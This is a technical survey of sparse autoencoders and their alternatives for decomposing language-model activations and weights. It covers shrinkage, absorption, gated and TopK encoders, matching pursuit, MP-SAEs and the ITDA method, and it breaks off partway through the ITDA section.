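# Alternatives to sparse autoencoders for decomposing neural network activations and parameters

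## Sparse autoencoders and their known limits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states, or activations, of a larger one, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal workings. It builds on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to language models with billions of parameters. Its faults have prompted several kinds of alternatives. Some change the encoder, build the dictionary from stored activations, or replace single directions with subspaces and regions. Others decompose the network's weights, alone or together with its activations,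 or go back to the network's own neurons.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream.

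Neurons, the single coordinates of an MLP's hidden layer, are the obvious parts to study, but many are hard to describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features some directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference stays low as long as few features are present at once. For example, a network can store two features, each zero most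 of the time and positive otherwise, in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h gives f₁ and the positive part of −h gives f₂, and both readings are exact unless the two features occur together. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a thresholded readout like this recovers nearly all the variance of two such features as they become rarer, while every purely linear readout misses at least half. They also warn that a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition. If a set of perpendicular feature directions is rotated away from the neuron axes, each neuron will respond to several features even though the directions do not overlap.

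### The dictionary and its encoder

Dictionary learning assumes that an activation x is approximately a weighted sum of directions, x ≈ Dz. The columns of the matrix D are the directions, and the entries of z are their coefficients, nearly all of which are zero for any one activation. A latent is one coordinate of z together with its direction. Calling a latent a feature makes the stronger claim that the network uses that direction, and much of the dispute about SAEs is over when the evidence supports that claim.

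D has more columns than rows. That rules out principal component analysis and similar classical tools, which return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. It also makes z hard to find, because many different choices of z give the same sum. Sparsity narrows the choice, but finding the sparsest z is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues tried several standard approximations and settled on something cruder, a single pass through a linear map and a threshold, which scales to billions of activations. They also worried that an iterative solver might extract information from the activations that the network cannot reach, since it runs no such solver. This is a conjecture. Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated it in 2024 but left it untested, as Shi and colleagues note.

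Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the equations in the form that they used on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The encoder computes each coefficient as

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder adds up the directions:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training adjusts the vectors $w_i$ and $d_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $c$ to minimise, on average over many activations,

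$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|.$$

The first term measures how far the sum is from the activation. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for sparsity. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every direction to match.

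Good early results made the method popular. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those where its coefficient exceeded 5. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in this way. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the model uses the latent's direction to produce its output. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents. In a smaller SAE, with about a million latents, they found one for insecure code. When they fixed its coefficient at five times the observed maximum, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow where it had otherwise written a correct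 one.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output. Because it approximates a computation rather than describing a state of the network, it makes it easier to trace how one latent influences another. Dunefsky and colleagues showed, and Shi and colleagues restate, that if a later transcoder latent is active, an earlier latent's direct contribution to it is the earlier latent's coefficient times a fixed number, the inner product of the direction the earlier latent writes and the direction the later one reads. No such fixed number exists between the latents of two SAEs when the path between them runs through the MLP's nonlinearity. A cross-layer transcoder extends this approach with latents that each read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a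 single latent can represent something that the network builds up over several layers.

### How researchers score a decomposition

L0 is the number of units active on one input or token position, usually reported as an average. It stayed below 300 in the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had between one million and 34 million latents. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. Researchers often divide it by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained. The same three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance.

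Two further measures look past the activation to the network's output. Both require a run of the network with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the token that in fact comes next, and the rise in this loss shows how much predictive skill the replacement costs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after:

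$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where p(t) is the original probability of token t and q(t) is its probability after the replacement. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree on every token. Cross-entropy is more forgiving, since it can stay level on average while individual predictions change.

Researchers often convert the rise in loss into "loss recovered". Deleting the activation increases the loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase avoided by using the reconstruction instead. Bricken and colleagues report 79% for the dictionary of 4,096 latents that they studied most closely, and 94.5% for one with 131,072 latents. They advise treating both numbers with caution, because they expect a long tail of features in which each further gain needs more latents than the last. The score also depends on whether deletion means setting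 the activation to zero or to its mean. These increase the loss by different amounts, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two.

These measures can disagree. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one direction of high variance, while a version trained on the network's output and later activations had two. When Braun and colleagues replaced the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, the output barely changed. The ordinary SAE had lowered its reconstruction error by representing variation that the network hardly used.

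A low reconstruction error is also weak evidence that the dictionary contains the right directions. In an experiment covered by the same survey, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only three of the directions. Another design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, recovered 99.9% of the directions under the same constant rate of feature activity, so the experiment does not show that SAEs in general fail to recover the right directions.

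### Where the method falls short

**Shrinkage.** The L1 penalty pulls every coefficient below its proper value, even when the latent belongs in the sum. Suppose a single latent explains an activation, with a direction of length one and a true coefficient a. The loss for an estimated coefficient z is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2 when a > λ/2. With λ = 1, a true coefficient of 3 is estimated as 2.5. Templeton and colleagues thought this bias significantly harmed their SAEs, regardless of dictionary size or compute. Hard thresholding avoids the bias by setting small coefficients to zero and leaving the others unchanged. Matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the best-fitting direction and subtracts its contribution, also avoids it.

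**Feature splitting.** When a dictionary grows, several narrow latents can replace one broad latent. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on a one-layer model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that decode into ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that larger dictionaries refine smaller ones, which is a fair reading of this case. But the dictionary alone does not show whether a split is a refinement or an arbitrary division, so its size cannot be used to estimate how many features the network has.

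**Absorption** occurs when a general latent fails to fire where a narrower one does. In an example that Shi and colleagues cite, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words that begin with S in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for that particular word fired instead, and it also carried the first-letter information. Removing it lowered the correct letter's score by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while removing any other latent changed the score by less than 0.5. Someone who used the S latent as a detector would see clean examples and miss the gap.

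A two-feature example shows why training produces absorption. Suppose feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, as "is the word *short*" occurs only with "begins with S", and their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and of length one. When both features occur, the activation is w₁ + w₂. A dictionary that contains w₁ and w₂ reconstructs it perfectly with two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary that contains w₁ and w₁ + w₂ also reconstructs it perfectly, but uses only one coefficient. Since w₁ + w₂ has length √2, the penalty under the loss given earlier is then about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, in which the "begins with S" latent stays at zero on the word *short*.

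**Unexplained error.** Every SAE leaves part of the activation out, and larger ones may not close the gap. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of dictionaries of different sizes on Gemma 2 9B, and Shi and colleagues report that the curve levels off with 18.6% of the variance unexplained. That number extrapolates beyond the sizes tested, so it is weak evidence for a hard floor. There is better evidence that the problem is systematic. The size of the error on a token is predictable across dictionaries, which means that large ones mostly fail on the same contexts as small ones. The missing part also affects the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents, and 39% of the weighted influence from input to output still ran through the error terms added to make up the difference.

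**Features with more than one dimension.** A latent has one direction and one coefficient, which suits a property that is present to some degree but suits the days of the week less well. Engels and colleagues found the days arranged in a circle within a two-dimensional plane in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A dictionary of single directions can only cover a circle by using separate latents for different stretches of it. Shi and colleagues cite a competing account of these circles from Prieto and colleagues, in which a similar circle appears when a layer compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

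**Computations spread over layers or heads.** Templeton and colleagues believe that training often spreads a feature across several layers, since nothing forces it into one. A dictionary fitted at a single layer then captures only what has accumulated by that layer. Per-layer dictionaries also learn the same thing repeatedly; in an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer latent at the first layer replaced a chain of seven steps. Computations can also be spread across the parallel heads of an attention layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, list attention to the previous token among the behaviours that are distributed across heads in their small model. Cross-layer transcoders do not solve this problem, because the analyses built on them hold the attention patterns fixed and do not explain why the network attended where it did.

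A transcoder with millions of latents may predict an MLP's output well and still compute it in a different way. In an addition example that Shi and colleagues take from Lindsey and colleagues, the transcoder has a separate latent for each sum, like a lookup table, but a good fit does not show that the network itself adds numbers by lookup. Bushnaq and colleagues argue more generally that replacement functions such as transcoders have a different form from the original network, which makes it hard to relate an account in terms of latents to the parameters and nonlinearities that do the computing. They conclude that such an account gives little guidance on which weights to edit to change a behaviour, and is a poor basis for predicting what the network will do on text unlike the text under study.

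An analyst might try to use the dictionary to interpret the weights, measuring the connection between two latents by how strongly the weight matrix maps one latent's direction onto the other's. Superposition makes this measure unreliable because each direction overlaps with many others, which add stray contributions to the result. In a 2025 report that they label low-confidence, Olah and colleagues found that the real and stray connections for one feature of a one-layer model were of similar size, so no threshold could separate them.

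### Training recipe or underlying assumption

Some of these limits come from how researchers train SAEs and others from the premise that activations are sparse sums of single directions, so they call for different remedies. Shrinkage comes entirely from training. The L1 term causes it, and a different rule for setting coefficients removes it. Training also produces dead latents, which stop activating and contribute nothing. They made up about 65% of the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues. Gao and colleagues later kept the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents, with a better initialisation and an extra loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error.

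Absorption belongs here as well, because the derivation above uses two perpendicular directions with no superposition, so the premise holds exactly, and the sparsity penalty is still lower for the wrong dictionary. It is less clear how to fix absorption than shrinkage, since any objective that penalises the number of active latents also rewards using one latent instead of two. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested parts of a dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which imposes a hierarchy in advance.

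Splitting is harder to classify. Makelov and colleagues generated data from a mixture of two Gaussians, so there were only two features to find, and showed that a random dictionary of 1,000 latents could reach a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. Shi and colleagues conclude from this that a split dictionary can score better on the training objective even when the data has no finer structure. The base64 latents may still reflect real features, but splitting alone is not evidence that they do. Each case needs a causal test of whether the narrow latents play different roles in the network.

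Circular features and computations spread across layers conflict with the premise of SAEs. Even a perfectly trained SAE would cut a circle into pieces and describe one layer at a time. The unexplained error comes partly from imperfect training and partly from the premise. Shrinkage and dead latents account for some of it, and better training should recover that part. Engels and colleagues propose that activations also contain a dense component that no short sum of directions captures, which a sparsity penalty would leave out however well training went. Their method of separating the two parts relies on an assumption about which errors are linearly predictable, so the proportions are uncertain.

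The mismatch with the weights is a separate problem, because an SAE could describe every activation perfectly without showing how the network computes one from another. This problem is the main motive for parameter decomposition, which splits the trained weights into components that sum to the original weights and tries to use as few of them as possible on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it should also avoid feature splitting, because the components an input does not need must be removable in any combination without harming the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines the two kinds of description by using one latent coordinate both to define a direction in the activations and to switch on a component of the weights. A more conservative response is to keep the network's own neurons as the units, or to train networks in which most weights are zero, so that the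 description applies directly to the network's computation rather than to a replacement for it.

| Limit | Where the fault lies | Approach that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Training recipe | Hard thresholds; matching pursuit |
| Absorption | Training recipe | Nested dictionaries |
| Feature splitting | Training recipe, at least in part | Nested dictionaries; parameter decomposition |
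| Unexplained error | Both | Better encoders, for the part due to training; the network's own neurons |
| Features with several dimensions | Assumption of single directions | Subspaces and regions |
| Computations spread over layers or heads | Assumption that one layer suffices | Cross-layer transcoders, for layers only; parameter decomposition |
| Mismatch with the weights | Choice of what to describe | Parameter decomposition; joint decomposition of weights and activations; neurons and sparse weights |

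## The case for a different encoder: thresholds and matching pursuit

The most conservative change to the SAE replaces only the encoder and keeps the central assumption that an activation is a sparse sum of directions. Finding the right coefficients for a given dictionary generally takes many rounds of computation, but an SAE uses only one. If that round produces poor coefficients, training will adjust the dictionary to fit them. Some of the faults that critics attribute to sparse linear codes may therefore come from the encoder.

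Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, work out what the encoder leaves out. For a fixed dictionary D, and ignoring constant offsets, sparse coding looks for the z that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where R(z) is a penalty that favours sparse codes. The proximal gradient method solves this problem in rounds. Each round moves z in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, then applies a correction that depends only on R. If z starts at zero and the step size is one, the first move produces $D^\top x$, the dot products of x with all the directions. For the usual penalties, the correction is a threshold. An SAE encoder is this first round alone, with a learned matrix and learned offsets that make up for some of the missing rounds.

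The later rounds matter because the directions overlap. For an activation x = Dz₀ whose directions have length one, Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, write the result of the first round as

$$D^\top x = z_0 + Hz_0, \qquad H = D^\top D - I.$$

The entries of H are the dot products between different directions. If all the directions were perpendicular, H would be zero and a single pass would return the true coefficients. The directions in an SAE's dictionary overlap, so Hz₀ acts as noise on the coefficients, and further rounds reduce it. An encoder's errors can therefore come from the threshold, which may bias the coefficients it keeps, or from this noise.

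### How the L1 penalty causes shrinkage

The L1 penalty lowers each coefficient by a constant amount, as the earlier example with a single latent showed. In the loss used here, which has a factor of ½, that amount is λ. A latent whose dot product u with the activation is below λ gets a coefficient of zero. This rule is soft thresholding:

$$z = \max(u - \lambda,\ 0).$$

At a threshold of 0.2, a dot product of 0.1 becomes zero and a dot product of 1.0 becomes 0.8. Training pushes the encoder towards these reduced values because they minimise the loss.

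Weak coefficients lose a larger share of their value than strong ones. A coefficient of 1.0 that shrinks to 0.8 loses 20%, while one of 5.0 that shrinks to 4.8 loses only 4%. Lengthening the latent's direction cannot correct both, because multiplying by 1.25 brings 0.8 back to 1.0 but turns 4.8 into 6.0 instead of 5.0.

Hard thresholding follows from a different penalty, which adds a fixed λ to the loss for every nonzero coefficient. Setting z to zero adds u²/2 in squared error, while keeping it adds λ, so keeping it gives the lower loss when u exceeds √(2λ). Because the penalty is the same for any nonzero z, the best nonzero value is u itself. With λ = 0.02 the cutoff is again 0.2, but an input of 1.0 stays 1.0.

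An ordinary ReLU encoder can use a negative offset to remove interference, but this also lowers the activations that remain, which a cutoff does not do. As a commenter pointed out under the post *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, an offset of −0.1 turns 0.2 into 0.1, while a cutoff at 0.1 leaves 0.2 unchanged.

Shrinkage is mainly an error in the coefficients, and an encoder can still select the right directions despite it. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) includes a proof that soft and hard thresholding select the correct directions under the same conditions, even when the data is noisy. Soft thresholding then adds an error of up to the threshold to each coefficient. However, the proof assumes the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary using these biased coefficients.

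### Thresholds that leave the survivors unchanged

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed the Gated SAE, which separates two jobs that an ordinary encoder does with one number. One linear map of the activation decides which latents are on, and another estimates how large their coefficients should be:

$$z_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > 0]\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i).$$

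Here gᵢ is the gate reading and mᵢ the magnitude reading for latent i. The sparsity penalty applies to the gate, so it need not shrink the magnitudes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that this design gives a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity than the methods then in use.

JumpReLU achieves a similar effect with a single reading. Each latent has its own learned cutoff θ, and its coefficient is set to zero below θ and left unchanged above it. The training loss directly penalises L0, the number of active latents, but a small change in θ usually doesn't change L0, so gradient descent gets no useful gradient. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate gradient. JumpReLU also gives no direct control over L0, so researchers have to train with several penalty strengths and pick the run closest to their target.

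TopK removes the penalty and keeps the k largest coefficients. Makhzani and Frey proposed this rule in 2013, and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) adopted it for language models because it sets the sparsity directly. Its drawback is that a comma gets as many latents as a technical term. BatchTopK lets some tokens use more latents than others by keeping the largest B·k coefficients across a batch of B activations. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so the code for one token no longer depends on the others in the batch.

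The table shows four rules applied to the same readings. AbsTopK, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the k readings furthest from zero, with their signs.

| Rule | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold at 0.2, no negative values | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with cutoff 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AbsTopK with k = 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

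Some rules fall between soft and hard thresholding. P-annealing SAEs, which *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) describes as an existing variant, replace the L1 penalty with a sum of zᵖ and lower p below 1 during training. This penalty flattens as z grows, so it shrinks large coefficients less. With p = ½ and λ = 0.2, a reading of 1.0 becomes about 0.89 and a reading of 5.0 becomes about 4.96. Soft thresholding would give 0.8 and 4.8. The closer p gets to zero, the more the penalty behaves like a count of active latents.

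### Whether coefficients should be negative

The case for AbsTopK is that many concepts have two opposite ends, and a single direction in activation space may separate them, as with "man" and "woman" or praise and complaint. A non-negative code needs two latents to represent such a direction, or it loses one side. Zhu and colleagues show a latent with positive coefficients on "man" and negative ones on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. In tests on four language models and seven probing and steering tasks, they report that AbsTopK outperformed TopK and JumpReLU. It also matched or beat difference-in-means, they report, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. That comparison matters because simple supervised methods had beaten SAEs at steering.

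But opposite directions can also carry unrelated meanings. In the earlier example of superposition, a network stored two unrelated features in one number as f₁ − f₂, which works as long as they rarely occur together. A non-negative dictionary can give each feature its own latent. AbsTopK saves a latent by using one for both, but that latent then has two unrelated meanings. Whether signed coefficients help depends on how often opposite directions represent a real contrast and how often they store unrelated features to save space. The man–woman example is a single case of a real contrast, so it gives no estimate of how common such contrasts are.

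### What better thresholds achieve

Tests on real language models cannot show how well a thresholding rule recovers the true features, since nobody knows what those are. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generate artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, so the sparse linear assumption holds by construction. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to trees in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. They train SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, at values of L0 from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each.

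Two scores measure how well the latents match the true features. The mean correlation coefficient pairs latents with true directions one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. The F1 score measures how well a latent detects its closest true feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had almost the same F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision. A nested (Matryoshka) dictionary had the highest F1, about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contain enough information for much better detectors.

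In one setting, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more from sample to sample, the older L1 SAE had the highest mean correlation coefficient of all the designs. Shrinkage evidently had not stopped it from finding good directions. Hard thresholds are worth using because they remove a known bias with almost no downside, but choosing among them does little to solve the larger problem of finding the right dictionary.

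### Matching pursuit on two directions

An encoder with a hard threshold still estimates coefficients from a single pass of dot products, which include noise from the overlap between directions. This noise can be large. For example, the unit vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.8. If the activation is x = 2a + b = (2.8, 0.6), the correct coefficients are 2 and 1.

A single pass gives a·x = 2.8 and b·x = 2.6. The first value includes 0.8 × 1 from b, and the second includes 0.8 × 2 from a. Using these values as coefficients gives a reconstruction of (4.88, 1.56), which overshoots the activation with a squared error of about 5.25. A cutoff does not help, because both directions belong in the sum.

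Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, takes the directions one at a time:

1. Compute the dot product of every direction with the residual, the part of x not yet explained. At the start the residual is x itself, so the products are 2.8 and 2.6.
2. Pick the direction with the largest product, here a, and give it that coefficient, 2.8.
3. Subtract its contribution. The residual is now (0, 0.6).
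4. Repeat on the residual. The products are now 0 for a and 0.36 for b, so b gets 0.36.

The squared error falls from 8.2 to 0.36 and then to 0.23. The reconstruction is good, but the coefficients 2.8 and 0.36 are still some way from the true values of 2 and 1, because the first step attributed to a the part of b that overlaps with it. Further steps can correct this if the algorithm accepts negative products. It would next choose a again and add −0.288 to its coefficient, then choose b and add 0.23, and the coefficients would approach their true values as it continued.

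A least-squares refit keeps the selected directions and solves in one step for the coefficients that jointly minimise the error. Here that means solving z_a + 0.8z_b = 2.8 and 0.8z_a + z_b = 2.6, which gives exactly z_a = 2 and z_b = 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits this way after every selection. Makhzani and Frey describe a variant that selects k directions at once, refits, and uses the remaining error to revise the selection.

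The example slightly understates what SAEs can do, because their encoders need not use the dictionary's own directions. A trained encoder could compute x₁ − (4/3)x₂ for a and (5/3)x₂ for b, where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates of x, and get 2 and 1 in a single pass. This works because there are only two directions in two dimensions. If the dictionary has more directions than dimensions, no linear map can recover every code, and adding a threshold only partly fixes this. O'Neill and colleagues call the remaining shortfall the amortisation gap, because the encoder learns one fixed rule in advance instead of solving for each activation separately. The argument for pursuit is strongest for large dictionaries, where the gap should be widest.

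### Training an SAE with a pursuit encoder

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built matching pursuit into an SAE. Their MP-SAE has no separate encoder matrix. It runs the pursuit steps on the decoder's directions, which training adjusts to reduce the final error. After each step the residual is perpendicular to the direction just selected, and the error never rises. An analyst can therefore add steps after training to get a more accurate code, but a TopK SAE tends to get worse when allowed more active latents than in training.

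Costa and colleagues base their argument for this design on evidence that networks represent concepts hierarchically. A general concept and its more specific versions lie in perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. Matching pursuit suits this arrangement because it can fit the general part first and then search what remains for the specific part.

The test used 20 artificial concepts, 11 of them parents. Three of the parents had three children each, and a child appeared only together with its parent. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, mixing the parent's direction into the child's latent. A Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this, but it wrongly made siblings' directions point away from each other. The MP-SAE exactly recovered the dictionary and the coefficients when the correlation within a level was 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the structure only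 partly, and at 0.9 every method did badly.

The result is clean, but the problem is easy because the 20 concepts lie in a 20-dimensional space. The test therefore contains no superposition, which is the condition that makes a single pass unreliable. The stopping rules also differed. The MP-SAE ran until the residual was nearly zero or the set of active latents stopped changing, while the other SAEs had to average 1.36 active latents.

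Most of the evidence from real networks in *From Flat to Hierarchical* comes from vision. With dictionaries 25 times as wide as the activations, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance at comparable sparsity in four models, including CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space. Ordinary SAEs on CLIP tended to learn separate latents for images and text, while the MP-SAE learned many that responded to both. Costa and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because pursuit removes whatever is specific to images or text in its early steps and leaves the shared content for later ones.

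They also found that the directions in the MP-SAE's dictionary as a whole overlapped more than those in an ordinary SAE's, but the directions it selected for any one input overlapped less. The dictionary can contain near-duplicates as long as the MP-SAE does not use them together. The same pattern appeared in a preliminary test on a language model with four layers and about a million parameters. Costa and colleagues say that they did not intend the MP-SAE as a generally superior design, and that a greedy method may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy.

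### Compute, and a problem with overfitting

Every pursuit step multiplies the residual by the whole dictionary, which is about as much work as one pass of an ordinary encoder. A code with 100 active latents needs about 100 such passes, and they must run one after another because each depends on the last, which makes poor use of graphics processors. On Gemma 2 2B, with 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens, training took about a day, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. Without a cap on the number of steps, training could exceed 100 hours.

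The extra compute improved reconstruction but made the latents worse. In Chanin's runs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, the share of variance explained was high, but scores on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, were poor. Probes built on a few latents did worse than probes built on ordinary SAEs. Absorption was also worse, the opposite of the result on the artificial tree. These were a few runs at one layer of one model, so on their own they would be weak evidence.

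The synthetic benchmark is better evidence, because the true features are known and the space is crowded. There too, the MP-SAE explained the most variance of any design but did poorly on both measures of feature recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then held L0 at 25 and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between the true features. As the overlap grew, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance but its feature recovery got worse, while every other design explained less of the variance.

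They conclude that matching pursuit fits the accidental overlaps between features. At each step, the algorithm can choose from thousands of directions, and in a crowded space at least one nearly always lines up with the remainder by chance. Training then favors dictionaries that make such chance matches useful for reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues had worried that an iterative solver might extract information that the network cannot access. The benchmark failure is different, but it also suggests that a weak encoder usefully constrains the dictionary.

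Every dictionary in the test has to mix some features, because its 4,096 latents cannot represent all 16,384. A defender of pursuit could object to this, but the other designs had the same shortage and recovered more features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept the limitation and say that SAEs on real language models face it too.

In data where activations really are sparse sums of directions, a stronger encoder produced a worse dictionary, which is the most serious evidence against blaming the encoder alone. It may still be possible to learn the dictionary with a simple encoder and use pursuit only afterwards, to compute better coefficients. Nanda and colleagues did something like this in 2024, when they ran an iterative solver on the directions of finished SAEs to compare them.

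### ITDA: a dictionary of stored activations

Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), the method of Leask and colleagues, also uses matching pursuit but learns nothing by gradient descent. Its dictionary consists of activations that the model has actually produced. Construction goes as follows:

1. Start with a small dictionary, for example of common activations, each scaled to length one.
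2. Take the next activation x from the training text and code it by matching pursuit over the current dictionary, with a fixed number of steps.
3. Compute the squared error of the reconstruction. If it exceeds a threshold τ, scale x to length one and add it to the dictionary, labelled with the prompt and token that produced it.
4. Remove duplicates, which can enter when similar activations arrive in the same batch, and continue with the next batch.

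A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error. Every entry in the finished dictionary comes with a piece of text attached, a convenience that no SAE offers.

The two-direction example also shows a weakness. Suppose the dictionary contains only a, the code has one step, and τ is 0.3. The activation x = (2.8, 0.6) leaves an error of 0.36, so ITDA adds x scaled to length one, about (0.98, 0.21), which is a blend of a and b. ITDA can add b by itself only if some activation consists of b alone. Real activations usually combine many features, so most entries are probably blends, and the procedure never separates them.

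**Training time and data.** Leask and colleagues report that an ITDA needs about 1% of the training time and data that an SAE does. An ITDA reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs in the comparison had used hundreds of millions. On GPT-2 small, however, an ITDA took 8 minutes on average and an SAE took two to eight hours, so the ITDA needed roughly 2% to 7% of the time. Even that saving is large enough to change which models a small group can study.

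Leask and colleagues built ITDAs for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, on a single consumer GPU, using a million activations collected separately. Public SAEs at the time covered models of up to 27 billion parameters. The dictionary for layer 40 of the 70-billion model had 17,939 entries. They show three hand-picked entries, which responded to the word "How", to expressions of surprise, and to offers of help with homework. Collecting the activations needed to run the standard benchmarks on either model would have cost too much, so they did not measure how well the ITDAs work at this scale.

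The label on an entry can mislead. The homework entry is labelled with the token "a", which doesn't indicate its role; the subject came from the surrounding passage. A full decomposition is even harder to read. For a token in a patent about a camera system, the largest coefficient went to a passage about electronic imaging of cheques, which makes sense, but entries further down the list came from a passage about preparing for childbirth, login instructions in Portuguese and a report on dental implants.

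ITDA also allows negative coefficients, and these were hard to interpret. The "How" entry had clearly negative coefficients on text about a detox programme, an offer of free shipping and a detention centre in Tripoli. Large negative values were very rare, but these examples don't support the idea that the negative end of a direction generally has the opposite meaning.

On Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, ITDAs generally recovered more of the model's predictive loss than ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B they were substantially worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues tested interpretability by having a language model describe a unit and then predict from the description which passages activate it. In their introduction they call the scores comparable to those of SAEs, but in their discussion they say that ITDA does worse than recent designs such as TopK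 and often about as well as ReLU SAEs. They also doubt that tests designed for SAEs are fair to ITDA. They do not recommend ITDA for tasks such as tracing circuits in models that already have SAEs.

**Comparing models.** ITDA's best results come from a different task. Two networks trained from different random starting points may represent the same information in rotated coordinates, so their activations cannot be compared number by number. Matching pursuit uses only dot products, which a rotation leaves unchanged. If the activations of one model were an exact rotation of the other's, ITDA would make the same decisions in both and store the same prompts and tokens. The overlap between the two sets of labels therefore measures similarity:

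$$S = \frac{|D_0 \cap D_1|}{|D_0 \cup D_1|}.$$

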